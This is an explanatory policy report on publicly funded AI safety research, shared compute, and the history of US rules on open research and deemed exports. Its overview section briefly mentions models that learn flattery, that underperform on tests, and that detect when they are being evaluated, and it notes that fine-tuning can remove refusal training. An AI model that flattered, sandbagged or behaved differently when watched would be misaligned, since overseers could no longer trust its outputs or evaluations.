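# Scientific openness and the spread of dangerous capabilities in publicly funded AI safety research

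## Open research, shared computers and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Governments in the United States, Britain and elsewhere fund part of this research and increasingly supply the computers it runs on. They want researchers to share what they learn, including with colleagues abroad, but they also want to keep the most dangerous abilities of AI systems away from people and states that might misuse them. These aims sometimes conflict, and in the United States the rules meant to reconcile them are often much older than the technology. One is a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, which leaves unclassified, federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

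### What the research is

AI can do harm because somebody misuses it or because the system itself goes wrong. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, deals mainly with the second problem. This is hard because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour by hand. It depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Developers choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, but they do not choose the weights, so the result can differ from what they wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives flattery as an example. A model rewarded for pleasing human raters may learn to praise a bad poem.

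One way to find such faults is to study a model's internal workings, a field called interpretability. A researcher feeds the model an input, records the activity of its artificial neurons (the small processing units that the weights connect) and looks for patterns that correspond to a concept or a plan, such as an attempt to deceive. In one proof of concept, such tools helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour. But models spread each piece of information over many neurons, and Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. Researchers also need the weights, or an arrangement with whoever holds them, because chatbot users see only the model's answers.

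Other researchers test models for dangerous skills. They may give a model the hacking exercises that security staff train on, or run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet. The difference between the groups measures what the model adds. These tests have known weaknesses. Models can perform below their real ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some tests, the model attempts part of a dangerous task, such as a step in developing a weapon, so the test materials and results are themselves sensitive. An evaluator with access only to a weak model also learns little about what a strong one would do.

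### Training, fine-tuning and querying

Much of the law on AI chips and models depends on whether someone is training a model from scratch, fine-tuning an existing one or querying one. The simplest way to distinguish these activities is by the amount of arithmetic they require, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Training from scratch starts with random weights. The model tries to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. For every token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, this gives a common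 rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the dimensions of a strong open model of 2024, takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Leading models need far more. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training one requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

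Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a much smaller set of examples, to specialise it or change how it behaves. The same formula applies, with far fewer tokens. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of a stronger model. At 10,000 tokens per example, a generous estimate, that makes 10 million tokens.

Querying a model, also called inference, does not change its weights. Computing a reply takes about two operations per weight for each token. The table below shows the calculations for all three activities for the 70-billion-weight model on four Nvidia H100 chips. The assumed speed is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for a busy chip in training. Real queries take longer than the arithmetic alone because the chips must also move the weights through memory.

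| Activity | FLOP | Arithmetic time on four H100s | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 125 years | data, expertise and a very large cluster |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, one pass | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 45 minutes | the weights, or a fine-tuning service from the developer |
| Querying for one 1,000-token answer | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | about a tenth of a second | an account with the provider, or the weights |

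A group that could never build a capable model can alter one in an afternoon. The change may be a safety experiment, but it may also remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, which is much easier once the weights are public.

A count of training operations is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Recent models reason at length before they answer, and they perform better with more computing power at that stage. Bengio and colleagues point out that this may undermine rules that set a threshold in training compute. Distillation causes a similar difficulty. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and so acquires some of the teacher's ability without paying for the teacher's training. The method requires an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can help less advanced developers catch up.

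### Why academic groups need outside help

Universities have little computing power of their own by these standards. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100) at a time. About 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

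Four chips are plenty for some safety work. The experiments in *ThinkSafe* (2026), which tested a method for making reasoning models safer with training material they generate themselves, all ran on two H100s. Larger models require more chips. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up two trillion bytes of memory, and a standard H100 holds 80 billion, so a group needs 25 of them just to load the model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, likewise attribute the heavy computing needs of some advanced safety research to the immense size of the models involved.

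It is less clear whether more computing makes research better. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation between greater computing resources and more citations, and recommends shared and affordable facilities. But well-equipped groups tend to have other advantages too. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a later study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reached the more sceptical conclusion stated in its title. For alignment, it seems safer to claim only that certain experiments on large models cannot be run without enough memory and computing time.

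One public remedy is shared compute, meaning publicly funded AI computing capacity that outside researchers can apply to use. The main American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), whose lead agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), lists AI interpretability, security and trust among its goals. Shared compute does not by itself give researchers full access to the strongest models, however, because leading companies keep the weights of their best models private and have internal systems more capable than anything the public can query.

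### Why governments pay, and why they want publication

AI companies do their own safety research, but the usual argument for public funding is that the market supplies too little of it. Many of the possible harms would fall on people other than the company and its customers, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing ground to a less careful competitor. Developers also disclose only some of what they know about the data they used, what went wrong in development and how their models did in internal tests. A government with no independent researchers to call on has to take much of this on trust.

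The British government's AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research whose backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The package included up to £5 million of cloud computing credits, which the UK government presented as a way to run experiments "beyond typical academic reach". The institute's rules allowed researchers anywhere in the world to apply, subject to due diligence.

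A government that pays for such work could keep the results to itself. The most basic benefit of letting researchers publish is that others can check the findings, which matters a good deal in a field whose measuring tools are unreliable. But few outsiders have the computing power to repeat an experiment that took a large cluster, which is a further argument for shared compute.

Publication also puts safety methods into use. A technique that prevents accidents does most good when every developer, including rivals, adopts it. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries stood to benefit from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety methods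 cannot always be shared without also spreading capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer, is now a standard way of making models safer. It also makes models perform better, and so makes them more useful for whatever purpose their owners choose.

Open problems and published results also show able people in other fields what there is to work on, and they let funders see who is good at it. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for applications to the British fund, states the aim of expanding the scale and diversity of ideas in alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute describes collaboration with the research community as essential to its work and has offered other grants of up to £200,000 to researchers worldwide.

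### How capabilities spread, and the question that follows

Capability diffusion happens when more people or states gain the ability to build or use powerful AI systems. Much of this is welcome. Open models let developers serve speakers of minority languages whom large companies overlook, and let hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines. Governments worry about a narrower set of capabilities, such as developing biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and about the general strength of rival states.

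Capabilities can spread in several ways. Published findings let a reader reproduce a method without repeating the failed attempts that came before it. People take practical knowledge with them when they change employer or move abroad, including much that never appears in a paper. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An outsider with access to a running model can use its abilities, and perhaps distil them into another model, without holding the weights. An actor with chips or computing time can train or run its own models, and it can rent that time over the internet without moving any chips across a border.

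American rules already restrict each of these routes to some degree. The question is whether extending those rules to shared compute, for example by barring researchers of certain nationalities or from certain institutions, would hinder international alignment research more than it would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The case for restricting access is that computing time and safety findings can help build dangerous systems as well as safe ones, and a government cannot take them back after giving them to a rival. Supporters of openness argue that a badly aligned system could harm people everywhere, no matter where it was built. On this view, a country that shuts out foreign researchers loses their help in preventing that harm, while a determined rival still finds computing elsewhere.

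A public facility cannot easily admit safety work and refuse everything else. Its managers can count a project's FLOP precisely, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or querying one. But as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes, it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities.

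The comparison therefore depends heavily on what each party could do without the public computer. The counterfactual share of a capability is the part that an actor could gain only through the restricted route. If a foreign laboratory can rent equivalent chips from a commercial cloud, closing the public computer to it prevents very little, although small additions to risk can add up over many decisions. The losses to research should be judged the same way. An alignment group that needs 25 chips to load the model and cannot get them elsewhere loses its experiment, while a group that can run its experiment on two chips of its own loses almost nothing.

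## 1976 to 1985: how unclassified university research came to be left open

The American policy of leaving university research open came out of an argument about the Soviet Union. From the early 1950s the United States and its allies agreed, through an informal committee called CoCom, on lists of strategic goods that their companies should not sell to Communist countries. In the 1970s defence officials began to worry less about the goods and more about the knowledge needed to make them, which people at universities could pass on.

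### Know-how before hardware

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is known as the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the Pentagon task force behind it. The members came from industry and government, none from a university, and they studied four industries: airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. They concluded that a country gains most from design and manufacturing know-how, which they described as "the detail of how to do things", and much less from finished products or, overall, from applied research. Buyers rarely discover how to build the current model by taking a machine apart, but they usually do if their engineers work with the seller's for several years, trying out each answer and returning with new questions.

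Bucy's task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they work. Factories delivered ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked highest, while sales brochures and trade exhibits ranked lowest. The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, although its four subcommittees had agreed closely. It wanted the government to control the most active channels tightly and put less effort into controlling routine product sales.

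This had mixed implications for universities. A published paper is more like a brochure than a joint venture, but the task force ranked training in high-technology fields among the highly effective channels. It wanted better control over the training of Communist countries' citizens at advanced American institutes and laboratories. It also wanted officials to monitor scientific exchanges between governments, though it had not studied them.

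### Pressure on researchers

Official concern grew over the next six years. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network in the West to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, lists the beliefs behind the alarm. Officials thought the American lead in military technology was shrinking and new weapons depended more directly on recent science. Much of this science also had civilian uses and private funding, which put it beyond the government's usual controls, and détente had multiplied trade and exchange visits. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises Congress, the Reagan administration's proposed countermeasures included efforts to influence the academic community.

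Some of the early disputes over open research concerned cryptography, the science of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the government, and in the 1970s academics began to publish powerful new ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two disputes that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned the organisers of an engineering symposium that some of its papers might break the arms export law. A Senate committee later found that the employee had acted on personal initiative. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to make sure of their universities' legal support. The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented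 or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It dropped the order in June 1978 after protests.

In 1980 the NSA objected to two grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation, and suggested that both men apply to the NSA for support. The foundation funded them anyway, but Adleman's award required him to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to this wording and negotiated its own.

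A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then proposed a voluntary system. Authors could send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal, and could ignore the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and the parties settled both cases. The agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that the system would become compulsory. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work thoroughly.

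In microelectronics, the government turned to export law. A December 1980 memorandum from the director of a Pentagon programme on very fast integrated circuits distinguished basic research from work on device design, fabrication techniques, process equipment and software, which researchers would normally not receive approval to publish. In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Cornell, MIT, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California protested to the secretaries of commerce, state and defence. Their text appears in the National Academy of Sciences' *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1982). They objected to applying the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data, to ordinary teaching and research. Nobody had previously applied either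 set of rules that way. The presidents wrote that, under the new interpretation, professors in some fields could not lecture with a foreign student in the room.

They added that no useful engineering course could separate basic research from design, and that the government should use its own classified facilities if it needed secrecy for the most sensitive work. They predicted that restrictions on campuses would drive good scientists into other fields and soon "leave us with nothing to protect". They had an obvious interest in the outcome and gave no figures to support the prediction.

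The most personal disputes concerned foreign visitors. In September 1981 the State Department wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a visiting scholar from China. In the correspondence, which the National Academy of Sciences reprinted, the department suggested that Qi should have no access to source code, hardware design data or unpublished government-funded work, and only "minimal involvement in applied research". It also expected notice before Qi visited any research facility. The university's president, Peter Magrath, replied that the campus was full of unpublished government-funded research, and that the notice requirement would force the university either to confine Qi to the student union or to contact the department several times a day. The department's official answered that he had meant only to open a conversation. He also explained that the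 law defined "export" to include releasing technical data to a foreign national, so a Chinese student might need a licence where a Canadian would not. That definition later became central to the deemed export rule. Magrath still declined to monitor Qi.

Not all academics agreed with the university presidents. At Stanford, a draft *Faculty Statement on Soviet Visitors* (1982) urged the administration to take "a more moderate and balanced policy" than the total opposition a press report had attributed to it.

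The largest intervention came later in 1982, at an international optics symposium in San Diego. Many speakers learned only days beforehand that their unclassified papers might violate export rules or their contracts. Defense Department officials worried about the Soviet and East European visitors in the audience, and some came to warn speakers in person. The National Academy of Sciences reported that speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. Most came from government employees or from work the Defense Department had paid for, so the department could have reviewed them months earlier.

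### The Corson panel and its evidence

By then a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, had nearly finished studying the problem. The panel had grown out of talks between the academy and the Defense Department in March 1982, and the department was one of its six sponsors. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, chaired it. Twelve of the 19 members came from universities, but the academy had also recruited people with long experience of secret work, including William Perry, a former under secretary of defence for research, Samuel Phillips, a former director of the NSA, and several executives of high-technology companies.

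All the members received security clearances and attended three secret briefings by the intelligence agencies. Six members with the highest clearance had two further meetings and wrote a classified memorandum. The academy also published an unclassified version of it.

The best-known figures came from Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. Inman (1982), in *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology the Soviet Union had acquired from the West. That figure does not measure theft, since the intelligence services also collected openly. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations. Direct exchanges among scientists and students supplied only "a small percentage", which Inman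 did not quantify.

The six cleared members accepted this account. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, found that nearly all the specific evidence of Soviet collection on campuses concerned visitors who abused their status as guests. Some strayed from their agreed subject or tried to evade travel limits, and a very few took part in plainly illegal intelligence work. The subpanel could not trace any significant loss from these episodes to an identifiable Soviet weapon. It also thought that some intelligence officers misunderstood academic life, because they were suspicious of visitors who spent long hours in the library on unrelated subjects, as most American researchers did.

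A government committee already screened proposed visits from Communist countries. It formally reviewed about 7 per cent of the programmes and judged that about a third of those, or roughly 2 per cent of the total, posed a significant problem. Usually the government asked for changes and the visit went ahead.

The National Academy of Sciences panel acknowledged a serious weakness in these findings. To show that a leak mattered, an analyst had to trace the information from its American source to the Soviet Union, into Soviet technology and then into a military system. The panel found plenty of evidence that the Soviet Union tried to collect information, but only fragments on how it used what it obtained. The interagency committee studying the problem had received its mission only in late 1981, and intelligence agencies had concentrated on larger channels than open science. The panel therefore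 had no documented case of serious damage through open scientific communication, but nobody had searched thoroughly for one. It had stronger support for its claim that open science was a smaller channel than others, because the agencies could point to serious losses through espionage and illegal trade. A later National Academies study likewise named espionage, diversion of goods and legal sales as the main channels.

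### Security by accomplishment

The National Academy of Sciences panel argued mainly that the secrecy needed to close even a minor leak would do a great deal of harm. Scientists who can read and criticise one another's work find errors sooner, avoid duplicating work and pick up useful methods from other fields. Secrecy slows this at home as well as abroad, and it may put able students off the subjects that matter most to defence. The panel cited the transistor. Its developers spread information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the American electronics and computer industries grew rapidly as a result.

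The panel preferred a strategy it called "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy. The United States would stay ahead by inventing and applying things faster than the Soviet Union could copy them. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union would learn something from open American science, but believed that American industry could put new findings to use more quickly. It had not fully tested this belief. In a footnote, it mentioned the contrary argument that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often and so had more chances to add new technology, and said the point deserved study.

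Controls would also achieve less than their supporters hoped. The United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of technology, and advanced countries such as Sweden and Switzerland did not belong to CoCom. Secrecy could not hide the most useful fact about an invention, which is often that it works. Once the first atomic bomb had exploded, trained scientists elsewhere could make good guesses about its nature.

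The panel did not want everything open. It recommended that the government consider classifying research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between this and ordinary university work it saw a small grey area, mainly in microelectronics, where a campus project might turn into a manufacturing recipe. It recommended no restriction of any kind on access or communication in university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

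1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science reaches application in a short time.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves process or production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other friendly countries that could supply it have equally secure controls.

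Research on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made copies of a single antibody) moved quickly but offered no significant military advantage, so it did not meet the test for restriction. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but advanced too slowly to give the Soviet Union a near-term gain. The fourth criterion is an early version of the counterfactual share. Restricting information makes little sense if the Soviet Union can get it in Stockholm or Zurich.

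For research that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel allowed at most two restrictions, both written into a contract or similar agreement. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part directly in a project it supported, but not from entering the building or attending classes. It could also ask to see manuscripts when researchers sent them to a publisher, and then had 60 days to seek changes, but the university kept the right to publish. The panel wanted agencies to regularly count the restrictions they imposed. According to the National Academy of Sciences list of its proposals, the panel also recommended that the government not use the EAR or ITAR to deal with grey areas in university research it funded.

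The panel also addressed a question close to the modern one of shared compute. It wrote that in "extraordinary circumstances" the government might try to ensure that resources it provided did not support citizens of specified countries who wanted to work in specified programmes. Its strong case for openness therefore did not give foreign researchers an unconditional claim on publicly funded facilities. But the panel tied any limit to particular programmes, and it thought the danger came from a visitor's long immersion in a project rather than from a casual look at equipment or data.

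### The text of NSDD-189

The government took three years to settle its response. In December 1982 the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a directive with the same title as the academy's report, ordered a review of how to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. Officials were to consider contract clauses and wider use of visa denials, and to weigh the benefits of any restriction against how much it would slow science. The review was originally due in March 1983.

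President Reagan issued his decision on 21 September 1985 in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, or NSDD-189. Its background section repeats the Corson panel's finding that universities and open communication had contributed little to Soviet gains, but warns that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry work more closely together. The policy itself is a single paragraph that follows a definition.

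Fundamental research means "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results people ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons. Whether research qualifies therefore depends on what normally happens to its results, not on its subject or how dangerous the findings might be. The definition still reflects the Bucy report's concern, since design and production, where most know-how lies, fall on the restricted side.

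The policy first states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." It then makes classification the mechanism for controlling information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories when national security requires control. An agency that wants secrecy has to classify the work under established procedures, and cannot rely on informal requests like the one Minnesota received.

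The directive also requires each agency to decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement. A university therefore knows the terms in advance and can turn the money down, as many would if the work were secret. Officials would have had much less reason to confront speakers in San Diego if they had followed this procedure for the Defense Department's own projects. However, work can still be classified after a university accepts an award, because agencies must periodically review existing awards for possible classification.

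The last sentence bars restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of federally funded fundamental research that the government has not classified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". "Conduct" ordinarily covers how researchers do the work and who takes part, so a ban on foreign participants in an unclassified project would need to be authorized by statute.

### The exception for statutes

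Scientists welcomed the directive, but some immediately noticed its last clause. Lewis Branscomb, then IBM's chief scientist, was on the whole delighted with the policy, but in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Branscomb, 1985) he called the clause a second and subtler "out" for agencies, after classification. He pointed out that the statutes it referred to included the laws behind the EAR and ITAR, and that much would depend on how the Commerce Department redrafted its export rules. The redrafting eventually produced the fundamental research exclusion, which made the directive's principle part of export law.

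*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was harsher and called the clause a loophole. It cited the memorandum sent with the directive to cabinet officers. The memorandum emphasised that agencies could still control unclassified information where Congress had expressly authorised them to, and did not mention preserving openness or using such powers cautiously.

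The critics were right about the wording, but a president could hardly have left out such an exception, since a directive cannot override an act of Congress. The exception is a problem in practice because it grows whenever Congress passes a new law. The Congressional Research Service later listed laws that permit restrictions on scientific information, including patent law, the Atomic Energy Act and several statutes passed after the attacks of September 2001. None required a change to NSDD-189. The later bans on dealing with listed foreign institutions also work without classifying anything.

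The Federation of American Scientists, citing Harold Relyea's book *Silencing Science*, also notes that NSDD-189 reflected the Corson panel's advice imperfectly. The panel had wanted to keep the EAR and ITAR away from grey areas in government-funded university research, but the directive left export laws available. It also dropped the panel's four criteria and the duty to count restrictions. The directive was more liberal than the panel on one point. The panel would have let an agency write a nationality bar or a 60-day review into a contract for unclassified work. Under NSDD-189, to restrict research, an agency must either classify it or find a statute that authorises the restriction.

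Later administrations kept the policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Corson Report and NSDD 189* records that George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2003, when fear of terrorism was producing new controls on biological research. The Defense Department also reaffirmed it in a memorandum on contracted fundamental research, which the Association of American Universities (AAU) published under the heading *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The department sent it to the officials responsible for military purchasing, who handle the contracts in which unwanted restrictions tend to appear. These reaffirmations directed agencies to respect the policy but left its exception for statutes in place.

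### Why openness looked safe in the Soviet case

The panel's confidence depended on the Soviet Union's weaknesses as well as the merits of open science. Anyone comparing this case with AI has to check whether the same conditions hold.

The Soviet military seemed slow to absorb new science. The National Academy of Sciences panel described Soviet weapons designers as conservative and the military research system as secretive and compartmentalised. A Soviet physicist might understand an American paper and still have no easy way to get the idea to a missile designer. The panel expected basic research to take perhaps 10 to 20 years to produce applications, which gave American industry time to apply it first. The evidence for slow absorption was mixed, however. The subpanel had seen no meaningful intelligence on how well information moved inside the Soviet system, and the RAND study the academy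 commissioned on Soviet science and weapons relied on earlier research because there was no time for new work.

American and Soviet scientists also worked largely apart. They read one another's journals, but a Soviet researcher who spent months in an American laboratory usually came through a formal exchange, and the government could review the proposed programme beforehand. This mattered because, as both Bucy's task force and the Corson panel believed, people acquire know-how by working alongside those who have it. Publishing a result gave away much less than training a visitor to reproduce it. Deutch and colleagues observed that the separation was already weakening by 1982, because private exchanges were increasing and officials had little control over them.

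The most sensitive military work was already well protected. The Defense Science Board task force had judged technology in classified weapons systems to be the best controlled of all, because only a small, identifiable group of people knew it and the Defense Department largely controlled its movement. Universities could remain open partly because the government kept its weapons designs elsewhere. Spies still obtained some secrets, but restricting campus seminars would not have stopped them.

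The panel expected some of this to change. Soviet collectors were paying more attention to universities, and campus research was moving closer to manufacturing. Tighter controls on other channels might also push more collection towards campuses. The panel did not claim that its conclusions applied to every country. The National Academy of Sciences summary warns that problems involving Third World countries might eventually overshadow the Soviet one. It also notes that the United States was then helping China to advance its industrial technology, and that observers generally thought China had limited capacity to transfer such technology to its military.

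## 1990s to 2016: the rule that sharing with a foreigner counts as exporting

In 1981 the State Department told the University of Minnesota that giving technical data to a Chinese scholar on campus could count as an export. The Commerce Department had a similar rule for civilian technology. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), that rule covered releases of data inside the United States only when the person releasing it knew or intended that it would leave the country. Companies asked for clearer language, and in 1994 the department dropped the test of knowledge and intent. Since then the law has deemed such a release an export to the recipient's home country, on the reasoning that foreign visitors may go home and take what they have learned with them.

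### How the rule works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its current rule, *§ 734.13 Export*, defines a deemed export as releasing or otherwise transferring "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States.

In the deemed export rule, "technology" means information, not equipment. *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), an outside review by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee for the secretary of commerce, gives the definition then in force as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. This information may take the form of blueprints, formulae, manuals, training or advice. Letting a foreign student work at a machine is not in itself a deemed export, but explaining how to build the machine may be. The rule also covers source code,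 the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspections of an item that reveal controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges that do the same. A laboratory tour on which visitors see only the outside of a machine would normally reveal neither controlled technology nor source code.

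People on student or work visas count as foreign persons, but American citizens, permanent residents ("green card" holders), and people with refugee status or asylum do not. The rule goes by a foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A person born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, and most exports to Canada need no licence.

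A deemed export does not always need a licence. The university or employer must look up the technology on the Commerce Control List and check whether sending it to the person's country would require a licence. If it would, and no exception applies, the institution sends the bureau the person's passport and visa, a résumé with no gap longer than 30 days, a description of the technology and usually a plan for protecting it. The Defense and State Departments review the application, and the FBI checks the person's name. In 2007 the review took 40 days on average, not counting time spent waiting for missing information.

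Most approvals come with conditions. The Inspector General quotes one that required the employer to monitor a foreign national's use of computers above a certain performance level, to make sure the person used them only for work.

### What the exclusions cover

Most university research never requires a licence, because published information and the results of fundamental research fall outside the EAR. Under section 734.7, information counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on further distribution, such as in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations also counts material that authors intend to publish and send to co-authors (including foreign ones), journal reviewers, conference organisers or people doing fundamental research. The EAR still controls some published encryption software.

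The fundamental research exclusion covers results that are not yet public. It appears in section 734.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The definition closely follows NSDD-189 and requires that the researchers have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". A professor can discuss unpublished results of such work with a foreign student if the group intends to publish them and is free to do so.

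A university can lose this protection by signing a contract that lets the sponsor forbid publication. The results then no longer count as intended for publication, and the EAR may apply to them. A sponsor may still read a manuscript to check that it does not disclose the sponsor's own confidential information, or briefly delay it to protect a patent. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance for scientists at a national laboratory, warns that accepting either a publication approval requirement or limits on team members' citizenship forfeits the exclusion.

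The regulation is somewhat more lenient when the government funds the research. Results can still qualify if the researchers obey every national security condition the government has imposed, including any ban on foreign participants, and are then free to publish. Under such a ban, however, the university must still leave foreign students off the team. A public computing facility that required its users to accept a nationality limit could create the same problem.

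The exclusion covers what the research produces. Under a note to section 734.8, it does not apply to controlled technology or software released to researchers so that they can do the work. Information that is already public falls outside the EAR anyway, but an intention to publish the experiment does not exempt a manufacturer's confidential design.

### A student and a chip-making tool

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a student visa is writing a thesis at a US university on a new way to etch silicon. The university has accepted no restrictions on publishing the work or on who may take part. The experiments need a chip-making tool, and the Commerce Control List requires a licence to send "use" technology for that tool to China.

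The student's measurements, the etching method and the thesis are results of fundamental research, so the student needs no licence to produce them and colleagues need none to discuss them. The manufacturer's confidential service manual did not come from the research, so giving it to the student, or explaining its controlled contents aloud, would be a deemed export to China.

Whether that export needs a licence depends on what the manual contains. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and in 2006 the bureau confirmed that information must cover all six activities to require a licence as "use" technology. A complete manual covering all six would meet that test, but a few pages on loading a silicon wafer and setting the gas flow would not, because they concern only operation. Instructions for designing or manufacturing the tool could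 need a licence without covering all six, because the list can also control development and production technology.

The university could apply for a licence, or give the student only the operating instructions and have a technician maintain the tool. A fellow student with a green card could read the whole manual, even if also born in China.

### The Inspector General's proposals

The requirement to cover all six activities nearly disappeared. In the 2004 report, the Inspector General argued that one person would rarely have the knowledge and responsibility to do all six, so the control hardly ever applied. For example, the control list included technology for fermenters (tanks for growing microorganisms) holding 20 litres or more, because they can help produce biological weapons. At least two of the nine universities the inspectors visited had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres in facilities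 usually open to any student, researcher or employee.

At the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, the inspectors found a controlled machine tool that could be used to make missile and nuclear weapon parts. They could not establish which foreign researchers had access to it or to its manual. The department that housed it had about 45 foreign guests at any given time.

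The Inspector General recommended replacing "and" with "or" in the definition of use, so that instruction in any one activity could require a licence. Senior officials at the bureau initially agreed to "and/or". The Inspector General also wanted the bureau to consider a person's country of birth, since an Iranian who became Canadian could otherwise avoid the screening that an Iranian arriving directly would face. Finally, the Inspector General recommended clarifying the official guidance on graduate students and on government review of manuscripts.

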